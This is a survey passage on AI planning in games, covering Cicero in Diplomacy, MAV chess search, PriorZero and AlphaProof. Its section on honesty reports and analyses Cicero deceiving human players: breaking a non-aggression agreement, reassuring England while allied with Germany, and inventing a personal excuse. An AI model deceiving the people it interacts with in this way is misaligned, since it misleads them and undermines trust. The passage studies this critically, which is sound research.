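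ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unknown rules, while Civilization has well-known rules but a long, crowded game in which important facts are easy to overlook. The best current models would probably do better on CivBench than those of April 2026, though perhaps with more improvement in following through on plans than in monitoring rivals. A model that preserves its reasoning can still refer to its plan ten turns later, which should help it follow through. Preserved reasoning helps less with monitoring, because if a model never looks up a rival's progress, its reasoning contains no record of it.

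## Cicero: a strategic planner joined to a language model

In the Civilization and ARC-AGI-3 tests, a language model had to supply both the knowledge and the plan. Cicero, an agent that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, uses a separate program for planning. It was the first strong system to combine a language model with a planner in this way. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

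In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can seldom push another back without support, so players need each other's help to advance, but no agreement is binding.

Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's games, play stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. With seven players, the average share is 14.3 per cent.

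### One turn, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays Austria. It has asked Italy to support its move into Bohemia, and Italy has asked in return for support for a move into Bulgaria.

Cicero first predicts what people would do in the current position. A language model trained on human games takes the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations as input, and gives a probability for each possible action. An action is a full set of orders, one for each of a player's units. A network trained by self-play, which does not use the conversations, adds some strong actions that people tend to overlook. Cicero then keeps the 35 most human-like actions for each player from the combined list.

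This forecast alone would be easy to manipulate. In one test position, the model predicted with 94 per cent probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model's prediction changed to Belgium, with 85 per cent probability. In human games, players write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as proof of one.

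The planner corrects the forecast by estimating how much each action would benefit the player taking it. It handles the other players one at a time because their conversations are private. If Cicero has told Austria that it is moving to Venice, it must not forecast France's actions as if France knew. Cicero then combines the six forecasts and chooses the action with the best expected score for itself.

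That action becomes half of an intent, which consists of one action for Cicero and one for the player it is writing to. For the other half, Cicero considers only actions that the recipient is fairly likely to play and that a person might suggest at this point in the conversation. It picks the one that would help Cicero most.

A second language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, turns the intent into a message. Meta took a model pretrained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. The players had not recorded what they intended by each message, so another model labelled the messages with the orders they seemed to imply. In the example, the intent includes Austrian support for Italy's move, and Cicero replies that it has ordered its army in Serbia to support the move.

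Two expert players, both authors of the paper, rated messages from 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them:

| What the language model receives | Fits the board | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

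About one message in eight did not fit the board even when Cicero wrote it from an intent, so Cicero filters its messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and they rejected 53 per cent of messages in games against people. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's intended action seem less likely. A third filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages. If the differences are large enough, it discards the three that would be worst for Cicero, such as one that reveals a planned attack.

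Cicero repeats this process whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it carries out its latest plan. In another example, it plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero puts the probability of an English retreat at 85 per cent and withdraws its own fleet as agreed. If England replies with hostility, Cicero attacks with the fleet. If England accepts on condition that Cicero also vacates Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would expose it too much.

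The planner's only instructions to the language model are lists of moves. Cicero can therefore propose a joint attack, but it cannot plan a question, an explanation or a well-timed disclosure. The planner also looks only one turn ahead before relying on a value function, and it does not account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. As with MuZero, most of Cicero's long-term strategy is in the value function.

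### The planning rule

To predict what a player will do, Cicero uses an algorithm called piKL. It gives each action a probability according to this rule:

probability of action a is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

τ(a) is the probability that the human-trained model gives the action, so it measures how human-like the action is. Q(a) is the action's expected score. The constant λ sets how strongly the prediction stays with human habits. To get actual probabilities, the program computes the right-hand side for every action and divides each result by the total.

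Suppose a player has two options. The usual move has a τ of 0.9 and a Q of 0.4, and a surprise attack has a τ of 0.1 and a Q of 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the usual move has a weight of 0.9 × e⁴, or 49.1, and the attack has a weight of 0.1 × e⁶, or 40.3. The attack's probability is 40.3 / (49.1 + 40.3), or 45 per cent.

| λ | Usual move | Surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
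| 0.02 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The two options are equally likely when λ is about 0.09. Above that value habit prevails, and below it the better score does.

The rule follows from an assumption about what players want. piKL treats each player as maximising

expected score − λ × (distance between the player's policy and τ)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The value of an action also depends on what the other players do. The algorithm therefore runs for 256 rounds, updating each player's policy in response to the others and averaging the results.

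The influence of τ in piKL never fades, however long the program runs, whereas the prior in AlphaZero's search matters less as a move gets more visits. This lasting influence is useful for predicting people, who keep their habits even when a better move exists. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested piKL on Diplomacy without messages. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher in play.

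Cicero uses six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3 to model its opponents, adjusted to the position, because some people play by habit and others calculate. For its own move, it picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ set to 0.003. In the example above, it would choose the surprise attack, since 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.007 is still far more than 0.4.

### Why self-play was not enough

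AlphaZero learned without any human games. In a two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play algorithms will, given enough computation, reach a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee disappears when players can cooperate. There may be several ways to cooperate, each of which works well only among players who share it. For example, a driver who has practised only with copies of himself may learn to keep left, then do badly in a country where everyone keeps right. In earlier bargaining experiments, agents trained by self-play completed their tasks in a language that people could not understand.

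The problem occurs in Diplomacy even without messages. Meta's researchers had a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but it did poorly in games against several people because its moves did not fit what potential allies expected. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the self-play but penalised the agent for straying from human behaviour. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

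Cicero's value function comes from similar training. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so the training games had no messages. The human-trained policy models all seven players' moves jointly, so if two neighbours often attack together in human games, it reproduces this without any record of what they said to each other. With the value function from self-play, Cicero averaged 32.0 per cent of the score against six agents that imitated people, compared with 25.8 per cent when the value function came from human games alone.

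### The online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its 82 opponents were not told they were playing against a program, and none of their in-game messages suggested they suspected it. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in all.

Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, nearly twice the 14.3 per cent that an average player gets. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its score as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent, but that comparison is less fair, because the seven shares in a game add up to 100 and a high score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, Cicero came second to a person who averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. It also won a 21-participant tournament within the league.

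The opposition was uneven, and 14 of the 82 people scored nothing. The short turns probably helped Cicero too. It sometimes contradicted itself, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that opponents overlooked this because people in a hurry make similar mistakes. The league is good evidence that Cicero was strong in fast games, but it did not test the longer negotiations that many Diplomacy players prefer.

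### Tactics or persuasion

A player can do well in Diplomacy by negotiating better or by choosing better moves. Some evidence suggests that Cicero's conversations helped. In an average league game, it gave or received support for 2.6 moves that the other player actually made. If it had kept to its plans from before each turn's conversations, the figure would have been 2.1. The human players averaged 3.5, so Cicero coordinated less well than they did.

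Tests against other programs are hard to interpret. Cicero's score against the six imitation agents rose from 32 to 50 per cent when it sent about four times as many messages, and removing the intents did not lower the score. The imitation agents had learned that friendly players write a lot, so they treated any player who did so as friendly.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew they were facing a program. They entered the orders they planned to give before each turn's negotiation, and they marked every message they sent or received as truthful or a lie.

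Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Supply centres are better evidence of its skill. Cicero finished with more of them on average than the human players did as each of the seven powers, though the gap varied widely. As Turkey it averaged 6.9 centres to their 1.1, and as Italy 4.1 to their 3.9.

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient played a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. When the recipient was a person, human players succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts and Cicero in 10.9 per cent. Part of this gap may be because the players knew a program was present. By the end of a game they could usually tell which powers Cicero controlled, and they may have discounted good advice from it.

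The team also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. These three used ordinary language in some games, sent only messages about moves in others, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The best arrangement gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, which could easily be chance, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's advantage over people therefore seems to come mainly from its planner. Conversation probably helped less, by letting Cicero arrange support and appear to be an ordinary player.

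### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero's planner kept it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the designers, went further, claiming that it would never intentionally backstab. To keep Cicero honest, the team trained the model that labels messages with intents without the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive. They found these turns by estimating how likely the other player was to complain next turn with something like "you lied to me last turn". During play, Cicero also bases its messages on the action it intends to take.

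*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases from the game records that contradict these claims. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. Once, after a ten-minute breakdown, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

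Cicero's architecture makes some kinds of false statement less likely, but it does not guarantee that Cicero will keep a promise. Suppose Cicero intends to leave England alone this turn and tells England so. Germany then proposes a joint attack, and the planner calculates that attacking is now the better move. Cicero's message was true when sent, but Cicero's plan has changed, and nothing requires it to warn England. The filter against harmful disclosures makes a warning less likely.

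The promise affects the new plan only slightly. The human-trained model takes it as input and assigns a lower probability to an attack, but λ is only 0.003. If the promise makes attacking a hundred times less likely than keeping the peace, the penalty is 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will therefore break the promise for any gain of more than 1.4 percentage points of the final score, provided that the attack is still among the 35 actions it considers.

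Promises about later turns are even less connected to the planner, which chooses moves only for the current turn. The future moves in an intent come from a model that imitates what people tend to say they will do. The filters also let some faulty messages through. In a test, the one that compares messages with intentions caught 65 per cent of the contradictions. Statements about life outside the game, such as the one about the girlfriend, have no connection to the planner. The designers blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent such statements.

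Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan doesn't easily explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had made its arrangement with Germany before it reassured England. They call this premeditated deception. Their evidence is the order of the messages, though, and the messages alone don't show what the planner intended when Cicero wrote each one. Another possible explanation is that the language model produced several messages to England, some reassuring and some revealing, and the filter removed those that would hurt Cicero's position. The remaining message could have misled England without any part of the program having planned a lie.

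The result for England is the same under either explanation, and both fit Park and colleagues' definition of deception. They define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Cicero was deceptive by that standard. Whether it was "largely" honest depends on how often it deceived, which a few striking examples can't establish.

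Wongkamjan and colleagues came closest to measuring how often Cicero deceived people. Their software found that Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76 per cent of its messages. People did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of those to each other. These figures are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. The software also compared only stated and actual moves in the same turn, so it would miss a false offer of alliance. On this narrow measure Cicero was more honest than its opponents, but they suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of its messages, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. They also lied to Cicero more often, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it and 2 per cent of those to each other.

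Parts of Cicero may also help detect deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to flag likely deceptive proposals from other players.

### Language models without a planner

Cicero's method needs a large record of human play and a value function that is useful only for Diplomacy. Its training data came from 125,261 games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets general language models play the full game, including the negotiations, without extra training or a value function. The team repeatedly revised the harness's text description of the board until a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish its games. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately. Finishing games reliably is a much easier standard than beating experienced people in a league, so these results don't show that general models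 play as well as Cicero.

Another option is to train a language model on the game. *DipLLM* (2025) does this for Diplomacy without messages, and the paper mostly compares it with a version of Cicero that does not search. COS-PLAY, the 2026 agent with a bank of written skills, also practised Diplomacy and has no planner like Cicero's.

A language model that plays alone can use everything it knows in both its moves and its messages. It can ask a question to test an ally, or consider how a lie might damage an alliance five turns later, neither of which Cicero's planner could do. But Cicero's separate planner made honesty easier to check. It recorded the move Cicero intended at the time of each message, so its designers could compare the message with that move before it was sent. A general model may write down a plan as it reasons, but it isn't guaranteed to follow that plan.

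## Chess and text games: language models inside a tree search

Cicero's planner relied on a value function that worked only for Diplomacy. Researchers have also put language models inside the search, where they do work that AlphaZero's network learned to do from millions of games. In some of these systems, the model also predicts the result of each action, so an error near the top of the tree affects everything below it.

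### First attempts with general models

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a frozen LLaMA-33B in a method called RAP (Reasoning via Planning). The model proposes actions under one prompt and predicts the situation after each action under another. Monte Carlo tree search explores the resulting tree. The main test was Blocksworld, a set of puzzles in which the player must restack up to five blocks in a given order. There, RAP also used the puzzle's rules to list the legal actions, and it rewarded predicted states that met more of the goal.

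Without search, LLaMA-33B solved 17 per cent of the two-move puzzles and none of the six-move ones. With 20 rounds of search, it solved all of the two-move puzzles and 42 per cent of the six-move ones. The much stronger GPT-4 solved 40 per cent of the six-move puzzles without search. But in a harder test with Llama-2 70B, RAP's success rate fell from 74 per cent on six-move puzzles to 9 per cent on twelve-move ones.

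Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, applied a similar idea to simulated household tasks, such as putting an apple in the fridge. Their agent, LLM-MCTS, starts without the objects' locations. GPT-3.5 predicts likely locations, and the search simulates situations based on these predictions. GPT-3.5 also suggests actions, which the search rule uses as its prior. Known rules determine the result of each action.

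On the hardest tasks, which combined three rearrangements in an unfamiliar apartment, LLM-MCTS succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 choosing actions directly. The search needed both kinds of knowledge. On easier tasks, it completed none without the suggested actions, and at most 3.2 per cent when it treated every location as equally likely.

### A chess model without a game engine

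Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, also did without built-in rules. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, presented the work at the ICML conference in 2025. Their model, MAV (multi-action-value), has 2.7 billion parameters and uses the Gemini language model's architecture. Given a position and a move as text, it writes out the new position, the legal moves and the chance of winning after each one. If the game is over, it gives the result.

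MAV plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four, and Hex (in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board).

| Game | Training positions | Where the games came from | What supplied the move values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.1 billion | Online games and an engine championship | Stockfish |
| Chess960 | 1.2 billion | Online games | Stockfish |
| Connect Four | 21.8 million | Generated games, partly random | A program that solves the game exactly |
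| Hex | 125.6 million | Self-play by a Hex engine | The same Hex engine |

Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn. The team converted each score s into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × s))

A lead of one pawn gives a 59 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of three gives 75 per cent. Stockfish spent at least a second on each position, so labelling the chess data took about a century of computing time.

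MAV learned to predict how likely a move's chance of winning is to fall within each of 64 ranges. Most of the probability falls within a narrow band for a quiet move, but it spreads across low, even and high chances of winning for a risky sacrifice. Scoring moves by the probability-weighted average of the ranges, instead of the most likely range, raised MAV's chess rating by 48 points.

In what Schultz and colleagues call external search, a separate program runs an AlphaZero-style tree search and calls MAV once for each new position. The program computes the prior from MAV's values, giving each of the five best moves a weight of e^(Q/τ), where Q is the chance of winning and τ is about 0.1. A move that is ten percentage points more likely to win therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight. The program also divides 5 per cent of the prior equally among all legal moves. With 30 legal moves, each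 gets only 0.17 per cent from this share, so a short search will seldom look beyond the top five.

If MAV's answer is not in the right format, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it from then on. This check misses correctly formatted answers that describe the wrong position, but such errors were rare. MAV updated the board correctly in practically every chess puzzle and in 99.6 per cent of positions with randomly placed pieces.

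| Player | Simulations per move | Average time per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAV without search | none | one model call | 2,923 |
| MAV with search | 100 | 40 seconds | 2,988 |
| MAV with search | 500 | 3 minutes | 3,131 |
| MAV with search | 2,000 | 12 minutes | 3,209 |
| Stockfish, level 19 | – | 2 seconds | 3,191 |
| Stockfish, level 20 | – | 2 seconds | 3,474 |

Search added nearly 300 points to MAV's rating, which was still rising at 2,000 simulations. MAV was far more selective than Stockfish, which examines roughly a million positions in its two seconds, but it was also far slower and 265 points weaker than Stockfish's highest level. Schultz and colleagues describe the result as grandmaster strength, but they warn that the ratings for MAV with search are inaccurate because they are anchored to a list for fast games, and MAV could not search at that speed.

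Search with 100 simulations also added 244 points in Connect Four and 171 in Hex. In Hex, however, a game engine supplied the rules, because the team had not trained MAV enough to keep track of the board. The claim that MAV plays without an engine therefore holds for three of the four games.

### Writing the search into the answer

In internal search, MAV carries out the search itself in a single answer, without an outside program. To train it for this, the team used Stockfish to build small search trees, wrote them out as text, and trained MAV further on a mixture of these trees and its original data. The trees follow the minimax rule, which assumes that each player chooses their best move. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each position and how many steps to look ahead. MAV then lists the best moves, writes out the positions they lead to, evaluates those positions, and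 carries the results back to the first move.

In one position, MAV initially ranked a move to d6 highest. After following its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. MAV played better with larger trees, up to four moves per position and two steps ahead, which is at most 20 further positions, far fewer than in external search. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 test positions.

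In internal search, MAV has to keep track of the whole search itself, and no program rejects a bad line. The team also stopped test games once one side had a lead worth twelve pawns, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

### What the chess result depends on

MAV is a language model only in its architecture. Its weights started random, it trained only on game data, and it can't hold a conversation. The experiment shows that one network of this type can learn the rules, the policy and the value function well enough for a tree search to rely on it, but it does not show that knowledge from general text improves planning. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to training a larger model on both games and ordinary language, but they did not try it.

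The result also depends on Stockfish. MAV was trained on values that Stockfish produced by searching each position, so its rating of 2,923 without search already includes some of the benefit of search. This may be one reason why search added about 300 points to MAV but more than 2,000 to AlphaGo Zero, although the games, rating scales and search budgets also differ. Memorisation does not explain MAV's strength, because only about 10 per cent of the positions in its test games were in the training data, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 were.

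### PriorZero: joining a language model to a learned world model

Most tasks have no equivalent of Stockfish to label billions of examples. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) instead combine a general language model with a MuZero-style world model that learns from scratch in each environment. They argue that the main difficulty is a "prior–dynamics mismatch". A language model can use its knowledge to identify plausible actions, but the reward depends on how the environment responds, and general text may contain nothing about that.

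The PriorZero paper illustrates this with Detective, a text adventure about a murder. Using the language model to choose actions led to low scores, with or without reinforcement learning. So did using a language model as the core of the world model, which the paper attributes to the difference between predicting the next token and predicting the result of an action. Using a frozen language model only to read the game's text led to higher scores, but they were still lower than PriorZero's.

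In PriorZero, the language model affects only the root of the search, which is the agent's actual situation. The prior there is an equal mixture:

P(root) = 0.5 × language model's probability + 0.5 × world model's probability

At one point in Detective, the agent has twice gone north into an empty closet and come back. According to the text, the hallway continues to the west.

| Move | Language model | World model | Mixed prior |
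|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| North | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| East | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The mixture directs the search west and helps the agent escape the loop. If going west turned out to be a mistake, the world model's value estimates could still steer the search elsewhere.

Below the root of the tree, PriorZero uses only the world model's probabilities. The world model represents these positions as lists of numbers, as in MuZero, so there is no text for a language model to read. Translating them into words would add errors at every step. Consulting the language model only at the root also saves computation, since each decision in training involves 25 simulations.

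The two parts have separate training objectives and take turns. In the text games, the world model gets 2,000 updates from recorded play, then the language model gets 200. To decide whether an action deserves a higher probability, the system calculates its advantage:

advantage = rewards over the next n steps + estimated value after those steps − estimated value now

Future rewards and values are discounted. A positive advantage means the action turned out better than the world model predicted, so training makes the language model more likely to choose it. This gives useful feedback long before the game ends, but only if the value estimates are sound, so the world model trains alone at first. When the team updated the language model from the beginning, performance collapsed in Zork I, a dungeon adventure with up to 55 possible actions. A frozen language model gave the agent useful guidance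 early on but later limited its performance. Removing the tree search caused performance to collapse in both games tested. These comparisons come from single training runs.

Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, which uses the same world model and search but no language model. PriorZero reached high scores earlier in two of four text adventures and finished with higher scores in the other two, Detective and Zork I. PriorZero needed separate training for each game, which took about 35 hours on four graphics processors.

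The gain was smaller in BabyAI, a set of gridworlds where an agent follows written instructions to find objects and open doors. Across 18 levels, PriorZero averaged 0.82 and UniZero 0.79. On one level, SynthLoc, whose instructions use phrases such as "next to", PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero 0. That level alone adds 0.05 to the difference between the averages, so UniZero would have been slightly ahead on average across the other 17, although the level scores and the overall averages come from different numbers of runs. The language model seems to have been essential for understanding one kind of instruction and to have had mixed effects elsewhere.

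### When search helps and when it adds to the errors

Search works best when the model predicts the results of actions accurately. If each predicted step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a line of d steps is entirely right with probability p^d. At MAV's 99.6 per cent accuracy on random boards, a 20-step line would be entirely right 92 per cent of the time. If accuracy fell to 90 per cent, that figure would drop to 12 per cent.

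The number of actions matters too. BabyAI offers 3 to 15 at a time, so even a short search can try most of them. The household simulator contains hundreds of objects and containers, and a search without a language model's guidance completed none of its tasks. Good suggestions make such a search possible, but Zhao and colleagues traced most of LLM-MCTS's failures to poor ones, such as repeatedly opening and closing a microwave.

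Errors in judging positions can get worse as the search considers more options, because it selects the options with the highest estimates. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average, and considering more moves increases this error. Zhao and colleagues saw a related problem in the household tasks, where wrong guesses about an object's location sometimes produced higher values than correct ones.

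Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a language model should predict outcomes instead of choosing actions when the outcomes can be described more briefly, because they expect the shorter description to be easier to learn. To plan flights among n cities, a world model needs only a list of the direct flights from each city, while a policy needs the best next stop for every pair of cities, which is about n² entries. GPT-3.5 did produce more valid routes when it listed direct flights and a search program joined them. For a tourist itinerary, they expect choosing actions to be easier, since a good itinerary is shorter than a full account of every sight in the city.

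Experience in the environment can also reduce a model's errors without changing its weights. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, by Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, an agent extracts short facts from each finished episode and checks whether they help predict what happened. It then uses them to propose actions, simulate the results and estimate values. In three kinds of text environment, the agent earned more reward than it did when searching without the facts.

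Open-ended tasks lack most of what makes search reliable. A negotiator has no list of legal sentences, can't predict the reply exactly, and may not know for months whether the deal was good. Schultz and colleagues say it remains an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation. Mathematical proof also involves a vast choice of actions, but it is an exception because a program can check each step.

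### General models at chess and poker

General models usually play without a tree search. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and Google DeepMind launched the Game Arena in August 2025 to compare them. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement that described language models as playing games "not very well atm!" In the first chess ranking, the models received positions as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the accompanying exhibition tournament. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* described the models as still far below the level of the main engine championship. Stockfish's rating had just passed 3,700 at the time.

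Language models have since improved at chess. In February 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Their written reasoning referred to familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. Google has since released newer models. The ranking is based on games between language models, so first place does not mean a model plays as well as MAV or a dedicated engine.

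In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, the small model COS-PLAY also uses, on chess and found it came close to much larger reasoning models. This fits the evidence from MAV that practice and good labels matter a great deal, even in a game people have written about for centuries.

Google added poker to the Game Arena in the same month, along with Werewolf, a game of hidden roles played in conversation. Poker would be difficult for MAV's kind of search, which starts from a fully visible position. A poker player has to consider many possible hands for each opponent, and each bet changes how likely those hands are. A high poker ranking shows only that a model beats other language models, not that it could beat a strong human or a specialised poker program.

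## AlphaProof: AlphaZero's method with a pretrained model

Because a program can check every step of a mathematical proof, Google DeepMind could run AlphaZero's whole loop of search and training on a network pretrained on text. Hassabis calls the resulting system, AlphaProof, the "most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture". Unlike PriorZero, which kept its language model separate from its planner, AlphaProof gets both the policy and the value function from the pretrained network. DeepMind tested it on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, explains how the system works.

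### A proof as a game

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. A Lean user builds a proof by entering commands called tactics. After each one, Lean displays the known facts and the goals that remain. For example, to prove that there is always a prime number larger than n, the user can define p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1. The user must then show that p is prime and larger than n.

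Proving a theorem in Lean works like a one-player game. The position is the list of facts and goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. Lean rejects invalid tactics and computes the exact position after each valid one, so AlphaProof doesn't need a learned world model. Lean is also the verifier, a program that reliably checks whether an answer is correct.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. The value of a position is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a goal splits into parts, only the part with the longest proof determines the value. If one part needs 3 tactics and another needs 7, the value is −7, not −10. This encourages the system to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

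Some of the resulting proofs are very short. AlphaProof proved an inequality from the 2020 IMO in two tactics. One applied a standard inequality between two kinds of average, and the other passed the rest to one of Lean's automatic routines with a few well-chosen hints. These tactics were hard to find because a tactic is free text, so the number of possible tactics is unlimited, unlike the number of possible moves in Go.

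### Pretraining and translation

The network has 3 billion parameters. In pretraining, it learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, with roughly 50 passes over the data. It then trained on 300,000 examples of human-written tactics from Mathlib, a public library of Lean proofs. From these examples it learned Lean's syntax and how to make initial estimates of the number of steps a proof still needs.

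AlphaZero can start every practice game from the same position, but a prover needs new problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. When the team already had a correct translation of a problem, AlphaProof tried to prove that Gemini's version was equivalent, and the versions it proved equivalent became new training examples. Gemini eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem many times.

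On 50 representative IMO problems, the translation was correct at the first attempt 60 per cent of the time. The rate was 81 per cent in algebra and 33 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and half of its training attempts were disproofs.

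### Searching for a proof

At each new position, the network suggests six tactics. Lean tries them, and the search discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. It then chooses where to look next with a variant of AlphaGo Zero's rule:

score = Q + c × P^(1/200) × √N / (1 + n)

Q is now 0.99^(estimated steps to a proof − 1). A tactic that finishes the proof scores 1, and one that leads to a 50-step proof scores 0.61.

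The exponent 1/200 nearly removes the effect of the prior, P. A tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets an exploration bonus only about 3 per cent larger than one with a probability of 0.001. The network's knowledge matters mainly through the six tactics it suggests, since the search can try only tactics the network has suggested. If the search keeps returning to a position, the network suggests six more. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, this first happens after about 2,150 visits.

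When a goal has split into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if any part does. AlphaZero must commit to a move and then deal with the opponent's reply, but AlphaProof can return to any earlier position, so it keeps a single search tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

### Training on the proofs found

AlphaProof worked through the translated problems repeatedly, focusing on those it had not tried or could solve only some of the time. Attempts were initially limited to 250 simulations, and the limit rose after failures to as many as 16,000. The network then trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, learning to predict each tactic and the number of steps remaining. It did not train on failed attempts, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which trained on both lost and won games. One in ten training examples still came from Mathlib, which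 may have helped prevent forgetting.

This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

### Learning at test time

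If search alone fails, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on the problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem, using the same search and training method as before, until it proves the original or uses up its compute budget.

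In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, Rute (2024) suggested why this might help. Separate proof attempts share no information, and the branches of a search tree share only their opening steps, so a trick that works in one branch doesn't help in another. Training stores the trick in the weights, making it available in every later attempt.

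Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students:

| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With test-time learning | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
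| With test-time learning | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With its largest budget, 500 TPU-days, test-time learning solved 14.6 percentage points more of the IMO problems than the 12-hour search did. But it used 1,000 times as much computing, and the comparison includes no search-only run with a similar budget. Search alone gained 4.1 points for every tenfold increase in computing between 2 minutes and 12 hours, while going from the 12-hour search to the largest test-time learning run gained 4.9 points per tenfold increase. Hubert and colleagues believe that test-time learning often finds proofs that more search would not, but these figures don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra computing.

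At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 IMO problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than all of AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

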